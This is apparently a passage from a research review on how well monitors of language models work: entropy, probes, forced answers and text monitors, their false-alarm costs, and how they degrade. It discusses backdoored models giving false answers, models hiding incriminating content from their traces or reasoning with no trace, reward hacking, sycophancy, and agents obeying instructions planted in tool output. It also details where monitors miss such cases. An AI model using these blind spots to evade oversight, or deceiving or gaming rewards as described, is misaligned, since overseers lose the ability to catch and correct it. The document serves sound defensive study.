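The gap grew from 0.44 to 0.65. Training changed what the model was ready to do but didn't raise its rating of the falsehoods, whereas the backdoors changed which answer received the high rating.

Asad and colleagues say the backdoored models behave as though they believe the false answers. If so, those answers are closer to implanted mistakes than to lies, and a deception detector should not flag them. A monitor meant to catch false answers would still have failed. But the models answer correctly without the trigger, so they have not lost the correct information. They may instead have learned to pair a false answer with a high rating. Removing the trigger and asking about the same answer again would help distinguish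 these explanations.

Probes could in principle find the correct answer in the hidden states when the rating leaves it out, but Cooney and colleagues' results for models trained to lie suggest that probes weaken too. The shape of the trajectory may not help much either. If a trigger fixes the false answer immediately, forced answers would favour it from the first cut, producing the same flat curve as an easy question.

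### Falling entropy and old thresholds

Reinforcement learning tends to lower a model's entropy even when the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. Suppose a model can begin a problem in two ways, one that succeeds 80% of the time and one that succeeds 70% of the time. Training makes the tokens in successful traces more likely, so the probability of the first approach rises.

| | Before training | After training |
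|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first approach | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Entropy of the choice (nats) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Chance of a right answer | 76% | 79% |

Entropy has halved, but accuracy has risen by only three points, and each approach is as likely to fail as before. A monitor that flags positions with entropy above 0.5 would have flagged this one before training but would not flag it afterwards.

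Xiong and colleagues tracked this loss of entropy in two small reasoning models, of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, trained only with rewards for accuracy and format. They also measured how well a text monitor could use the traces to detect the influence of planted hints. They scored the monitor by multiplying the share of influenced traces that it flags by the share of uninfluenced traces that it does not flag.

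In most of the tests, versions of the model with lower entropy were easier to monitor. On medical questions, the correlation between entropy and ease of monitoring was about −0.82 for the smaller model. The versions came from the same training runs, so this correlation doesn't prove that lower entropy caused the improvement. Still, the same training could help a monitor that reads the text while making an entropy threshold out of date.

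A fixed threshold should become less suitable when a model's typical entropy changes, although Xiong and colleagues did not measure thresholds. How much less suitable may depend on the training data. Training the smaller model on hard problems gave an average monitorability of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that successes on the hard problems were too rare for training to concentrate the model's probabilities. If they are right, an operator can't correct a threshold based only on how long the model was trained.

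Relative thresholds should be less affected than fixed ones by a general shift in confidence. The online version of DeepConf sets its threshold from new traces for each problem, and Guan and colleagues' early-stopping method compares recent entropy with the average for the trace so far. Zhao's steady-fall rule has no such adjustment. Entropy rises by chance less often when a model is surer of its answers, so training that makes the model surer would make more traces count as steady, even if they were no more reliable.

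Forced answers may also become less informative. Xiong and colleagues measured attention, the mechanism through which a model uses earlier tokens, and found that monitorability was higher when the final answer drew more on the prompt and less on the trace. They warn of a false sense of monitorability, in which the trace looks informative but doesn't determine the answer. If the answer depends mostly on the prompt, forcing the model to answer at successive points in the trace would give a nearly flat confidence trajectory.

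Reported belief can also change between model generations. Asad and colleagues tested two models from the same developer, DeepSeek-R1 and the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with the Neutral prompt.

| Model and benchmark | Share deceptive | Belief, deceptive | Belief, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, MASK | 64.1% | 0.212 | 0.836 |
| V4.1-Flash, MASK | 31.0% | 0.569 | 0.922 |
| R1, DeceptionBench | 54.7% | 0.482 | 0.881 |
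| V4.1-Flash, DeceptionBench | 4.8% | 0.893 | 0.930 |

A cutoff of 0.5 falls between R1's two averages on both benchmarks but below all four of V4.1-Flash's. The newer model's averages for deceptive answers come from only 27 usable responses for MASK and 7 for DeceptionBench, and age is not the only difference between the models. Even so, an operator who kept the old cutoff for the newer model would be relying on a distribution that may no longer apply.

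A probe has to be rebuilt, or at least rechecked, for each model, because its weights apply to specific positions in the hidden state, and the same position may not mean the same thing in another model. Further training of a single model can also move the relevant information, though usually less abruptly than a change of architecture.

### Harder problems with less written reasoning

Recalibration can't help when a model doesn't write out its reasoning, because there is no trajectory to recalibrate. The UK AI Security Institute tracks this problem when it tests models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor and colleagues, who wrote the accompanying technical report, add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. One example is GPT-6 Astra's ability, described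 earlier, to solve hard mathematics problems with no written working.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a broader set of tasks and puts the model's time horizon without a trace at probably 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. This horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly everything in the test set. The same researchers' earlier median prediction, based on data up to April 2026, was that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

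OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle found that models with lower perplexity after the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text, were better at solving problems without a trace. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every actual next token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this relationship. Developers pursue lower perplexity because it makes models more capable, so training can reduce a model's need for a trace even without any attempt to evade a monitor.

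Some changes in architecture have the same effect. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, as draganover notes, which runs text through the same layers several times. Each token can therefore involve more successive steps of computation. The argument that long chains of reasoning must pass through the written trace still applies, but the model can complete longer chains before it needs to write anything down.

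If a model writes no trace, the measurements before and after reasoning are the same single point, which has no slope, reversals or volatility. If it writes a trace but has already worked out the answer, there are many points, but the forced answers are the same from the beginning and the curve is flat. In both cases, the final confidence is still available to a monitor, but the trajectory's shape provides little or no information.

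TRACE can already misclassify an honest answer as a hack when a question needs no written reasoning, and stronger models can answer more questions this way. Suppose a capable model solves a problem honestly before writing anything, and its forced answers earn average rewards of 0.90, 0.95, 1, 1 and 1 at the five cuts used earlier. Its TRACE score is about 0.98, higher than the imaginary loophole user's 0.925. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging the honest model would therefore miss the loophole user.

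When there is no trace, a monitor could still use the model's hidden states. It could apply a probe at the end of the prompt, where Cox and colleagues could already predict many answers, or compare readings from successive layers. But a single reading from the prompt is a static probe, and a series across layers measures something different from a series across written reasoning, so evidence about one series doesn't carry over to the other.

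A model that can work without a trace also may not always do so. OpenAI calls this ability an imperfect proxy for monitorability, and AISI, according to 凤凰网科技, still considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning. Long agent tasks may still produce long traces. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer traces are typically easier to monitor, so monitorability may fall most on tasks that used to need long traces and now need only short ones.

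Models may also gain control over what they do write in a trace. When GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's newest model, Korbak, Carroll and Baker judged that the ability to control a trace's contents was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its trace better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. In AISI's tests, recent models were better at leaving out specified content when instructed to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Neither the system card nor AISI's tests show whether a model can similarly control its token entropy or hidden states.

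### What an adequate robustness test would contain

A robustness test should fix the score and its threshold on one set of traces, change one thing, then test both again on the same problems. The right comparison depends on what was changed.

| What changes | Comparison needed |
|---|---|
| The input | The same questions before and after, with alterations that raise confidence as well as ones that lower it, and separate results where the answer stayed the same |
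| Reward for the signal | Two copies of a model with identical training, except that only one has the score in its reward |
| The answer treated as true | Taught falsehoods against both right answers and the model's ordinary mistakes |
| The model generation | The old threshold and a recalibrated one, on the old and new models |

AUROC alone would miss some of these failures because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. If training halves every score, AUROC stays the same, but a monitor that keeps its old threshold may flag nothing. The test should report misses and false alarms at the original threshold as well as the within-problem AUROC. It should also evaluate final confidence and trace length under the same changes, because the shape score might still be the best of the three after it deteriorates, or might hold up only because trace length does.

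The labels must not depend on the signal under test. TRACE's counterfactual check, which removes the loophole and tests whether the model still succeeds, meets this requirement. A text monitor's verdict would be a poor label if training has changed what the model writes, because the monitor could miss the same cases that the score misses.

The results have to include responses with no usable measurement. A model may skip its trace, stop after a few tokens or decline to rate its belief, and leaving those cases out could make a signal seem stable even when it no longer applies to most of the model's responses. The results should show how often each signal was available and its error rate when it was.

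The test also needs enough examples of the misbehaviour. GPT-OSS's DeceptionBench results are based on 33 deceptive responses. If a monitor caught 80% of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from roughly 66% to 94%. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus five points would take about 250 independent deceptive cases for each model and each kind of change.

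## False alarms, cost and access in a working monitor

Misbehaviour is rare in ordinary use, so even a monitor with a low error rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor scores 100,000 traces, of which 100 are bad. It catches 40% of the bad traces and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). That gives 40 real alarms and 4,995 false ones, so about one alarm in 126 is real.

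The 40% is close to what Chrabąszcz and colleagues achieved for harmful answers that followed safe-looking traces. In this example, using their trajectory classifier instead of the static probe would add about four real alarms to a list of 5,000.

Many test sets contain far more misbehaviour, which makes alarms look more reliable. If half the traces were bad, as in the test of the detector for deceptive agents, 89% of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

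### Second checks and stricter thresholds

An operator can reduce false alarms by sending every flagged trace to a second monitor or by raising the first monitor's threshold. The table is based on the assumptions that the second monitor keeps 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, and that raising the threshold lowers the first monitor's false-positive rate to 0.1% but leaves it catching only 10% of the bad traces.

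| Setup | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 40 | 4,995 | 0.8% |
| With a second check | 36 | 250 | 12.6% |
| With a stricter threshold | 10 | 100 | 9.1% |

At five minutes per alarm, a person would need about 420 hours to review the first list and 24 hours to review the second.

A second check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first monitor. Two scores that respond to hesitation would tend to flag the same hard questions. A text monitor would probably make different mistakes, but if it reads only the trace, it will miss many harmful answers whose traces look safe, so it would also need to see the answer or the agent's actions.

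The second check also can't recover the 60 bad traces that the first monitor missed, so the first threshold has to be loose when a second check follows it.

### Why AUROC hides the problem

AUROC doesn't depend on how rare misbehaviour is. It averages the detection rate over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, and an operator who can tolerate at most 5% uses only a twentieth of that range.

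Two hypothetical monitors both have an AUROC of 0.90. With the first, one tenth of the harmless traces score above every bad trace, and the rest score below every bad trace. With the second, 80% of the bad traces score above every harmless one, and the other 20% are ranked randomly among the harmless ones. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the first monitor catches none of the bad traces and the second catches 81% of them.

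Real monitors can also have similar AUROCs but very different detection rates. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with text monitors on agents that secretly pursued a second task. The text monitors saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning. On one set of environments, the best AUROC was 0.987 for a probe and 0.977 for a text monitor. At a false-positive rate of 1%, one probe's detection rate for sabotage steps by Qwen3.5-397B was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than the text monitor's. The researchers set each threshold on the test data, so both detection rates may be too high.

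A threshold chosen in advance can miss every case it is meant to catch. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) used probes to predict whether an agent would obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. Gao ran each test case ten times and set thresholds on separate cases. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 over individual runs, but at the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once.

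That probe raised no false alarms either, so part of the problem was a threshold too high for the new cases. Another probe had the opposite problem: its threshold was meant to allow false alarms in 10% of cases, but it raised them in 18.7%.

Setting a threshold with a low false-positive rate also requires many harmless examples. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless traces. If a given threshold has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance that all m traces score below it is 0.95 to the power m. This chance drops below 5% at m = 59, so the operator needs at least 59 examples to be 95% confident that the chosen threshold's false-positive rate is no higher than 5%. By the same formula, a rate of 0.1% requires 2,995 examples.

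### More checks, more false alarms

A monitor that follows a trajectory can raise an alarm at any point. Gao calculates that a false-positive rate of 5% per check becomes 40% over ten independent checks and 64% over twenty. Keeping the overall rate at 5% over twenty checks would require a rate of only 0.26% per check. Neighbouring readings in a trajectory are usually similar, so the increase should be slower in practice, but an operator still has to measure false alarms per trace. Hollinsworth and colleagues' 1% false-positive rate is per step. If the steps were independent, an honest agent taking 50 steps would have a 39% chance of triggering at least one false alarm.

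Long inputs have a similar effect on probes that use their highest score. Kramár and colleagues trained probes for cyberattack requests only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines its scores | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
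| Highest weighted average over any 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Sum of 20 separate maxima | 0% | 82.1% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every attack, and the probe with 20 maxima flagged most harmless prompts. The probes differ in other ways, but the pattern resembles the length effect in DeepConf's lowest group confidence.

### What each signal costs and who can measure it

Token probabilities need the least extra compute of any signal because the model calculates them anyway. In the ERR+ study, Jiang and colleagues obtained token entropy without extra inference compute. Stopping traces early based on confidence can also save tokens.

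Probes need only a small calculation on hidden states the model has already computed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Training costs more. For Kramár and colleagues, training on data that included very long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, and this expense can recur with each new model.

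Forced answers take far more computation. Zhao needed about 25 short continuations per question, or roughly 1,500 tokens, even though the traces were short. With five answers of similar length after each step, a 100-step trace would need about 30,000 tokens. At 1,500 tokens each, checking all 100,000 traces in the earlier example would take 150 million tokens. Checking only the 5,035 flagged traces would take about 7.6 million, so forced answers are better suited to a second check than to screening every trace.

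| Signal | Extra computation | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy or confidence | Almost none | The developer, or a customer who receives token probabilities for the trace |
| Probe | A small calculation per token | The developer, or anyone running an open model |
| Forced answers | One or more answers at every cut | Anyone who can make the model continue from a prefix |
| Reported belief | One more question | Anyone who can question the model |
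| Trace length and word counts | Almost none | Anyone with the full trace |
| Text monitor | A second model reads the text | Anyone with the text |

A customer may receive probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens. DeepConf needs the top 20, and calculating exact entropy requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

An outsider who has only the text of a trace could run it through an open model, but the resulting probabilities would reflect the open model's uncertainty rather than that of the model that wrote the trace. The outsider can still use a text monitor and measure trace length, which often predicted wrong answers about as well as the confidence scores did. If the provider shows only a summary of the trace, the outsider can't measure its true length either.

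### Nine hard tasks for reading traces

A monitor also has to work on data unlike its training examples. In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues published nine tasks on which a text monitor that reads the trace does poorly. They compared three kinds of probe, a classifier based on word frequencies, and four versions of a GPT-5.2 text monitor. Each version received a task description, either alone or with a few labelled examples, and gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score.

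One task is to predict how undecided a model is partway through its reasoning. The researchers cut Qwen3-32B's traces after each sentence, forced an answer to a multiple-choice question and calculated the entropy over the options. Each method then had to predict this entropy from the truncated trace. An accurate prediction that takes little compute would give a monitor the forced-answer trajectory without the extra compute of forcing answers.

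The measure is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. The familiar data were mostly graduate-level science questions, and the new data came from four other datasets.

| Method | Familiar data | New data (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 0.42 | −0.88 |
| Text monitor, description only | 0.25 | −1.64 |
| Text monitor, with examples | 0.24 | −2.28 |
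| Word-frequency classifier | 0.15 | Negative |
| Linear probe and sparse-autoencoder probe | Negative | Negative |

No method generalised, though R² may make the failure look worse than it is. Average entropy was only about 0.03 nats on one new dataset and 0.45 on another. Suppose entropy on a dataset has a variance of only 0.01, and a method ranks every prefix correctly but its estimates are always 0.3 too high. Its squared error is 0.09, so R² is 1 − 0.09/0.01, or −8. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the methods may detect something real about confidence but put it on the wrong scale. A monitor with a fixed threshold would fail whether or not they are right.

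The target also depends somewhat on how the researchers ask for the answer. Across five phrasings, the entropies after different sentences had an average rank correlation of 0.62. Length is not a useful proxy for entropy here, with a correlation of only −0.09.

On the seven other tasks with two possible outcomes, attention probes and word-frequency classifiers had the best average performance on new data, but no method was best on every task. In predicting whether the model was about to stop reasoning, every probe had an AUROC above 0.90 after training on other subjects, while the text monitors did worse than chance. The probes had far more training examples than the text monitors, which received a handful at most.

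The results for hints were less one-sided. Ivanova and colleagues used the Stanford professor hint and, like Xiong and colleagues, scored each method by multiplying its success rates on influenced and uninfluenced traces, so random guessing scores 0.25. On familiar data, text monitors led with 0.77, and the attention probe scored 0.60. On new data, which covered only 20 questions about everyday physical reasoning, the attention probe scored 0.67, the text monitor without examples fell to 0.46, and the word-frequency classifier fell from 0.65 to 0.40.

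In a task about whether a model had agreed with a user just to please them, the entropy of forced answers alone reached an AUROC of 0.83 on new data. But the sycophantic traces came from different questions than the other traces did. A user's opinion often changed the model's answer to those questions, so entropy may have identified the questions rather than the sycophancy itself.

The other task removes that advantage by comparing common and rare answers to the same question, with traces of similar length. A classifier using the average, spread, minimum and maximum of entropy over the trace scored about 0.25, no better than chance. A rare answer isn't misbehaviour, so this result doesn't show whether entropy can detect sycophancy among answers to the same question.

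### Probes in production

Google and Anthropic have both published accounts of probes built for production. Research by Kramár and colleagues informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When choosing thresholds, the researchers weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare.

Anthropic's probe reads Claude's hidden states as the model writes to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It keeps a moving average of the scores, so a single high-scoring token is unlikely to trigger it. If the average passes a threshold, a text classifier examines the exchange, and the final score combines the two. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the whole system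 flagged 0.05% for refusal. The flag rate doesn't separate correct refusals from false alarms.

Both systems target misuse by people. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system for detecting misbehaviour by the models themselves. Its first layer is activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and human responders. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect reward hacking in real time.

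### Combining probes with text monitors

Probes and text monitors can make up for each other's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe combined with a small text classifier missed fewer attacks than either alone or two text classifiers together. The probe's scores correlated less with the small classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a probe combined with a text monitor also beat either alone, except with the most compute-intensive monitor tested.

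Google's researchers got a similar result by using the probe for the clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide.

A probe may add most when the text contains no evidence of a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Seven of the models came from a study by Cooney and colleagues, which had found probes ineffective. The new probes, trained on a much larger set of falsehoods, had AUROCs above 0.90 for five of the eight models and 0.63 for the worst. However, a simpler measure did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probes. For this measure, the researchers asked whether the model had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

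Gao measured what combining adds at a strict threshold. The table gives detection rates with thresholds intended to allow at most 5% false alarms.

| What the monitor predicts | Text-based score | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 38% | 50% | 64% |
| Whether the model will refuse | 61% | 72% | 72% |
| Whether an agent will obey planted instructions | 5% | 5% | 3% |

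Combining the scores helped substantially with high-stakes requests. For refusals, the gain over the text-based score came from the probe. For planted instructions, each score alone caught two of the 38 cases and the combination caught one.
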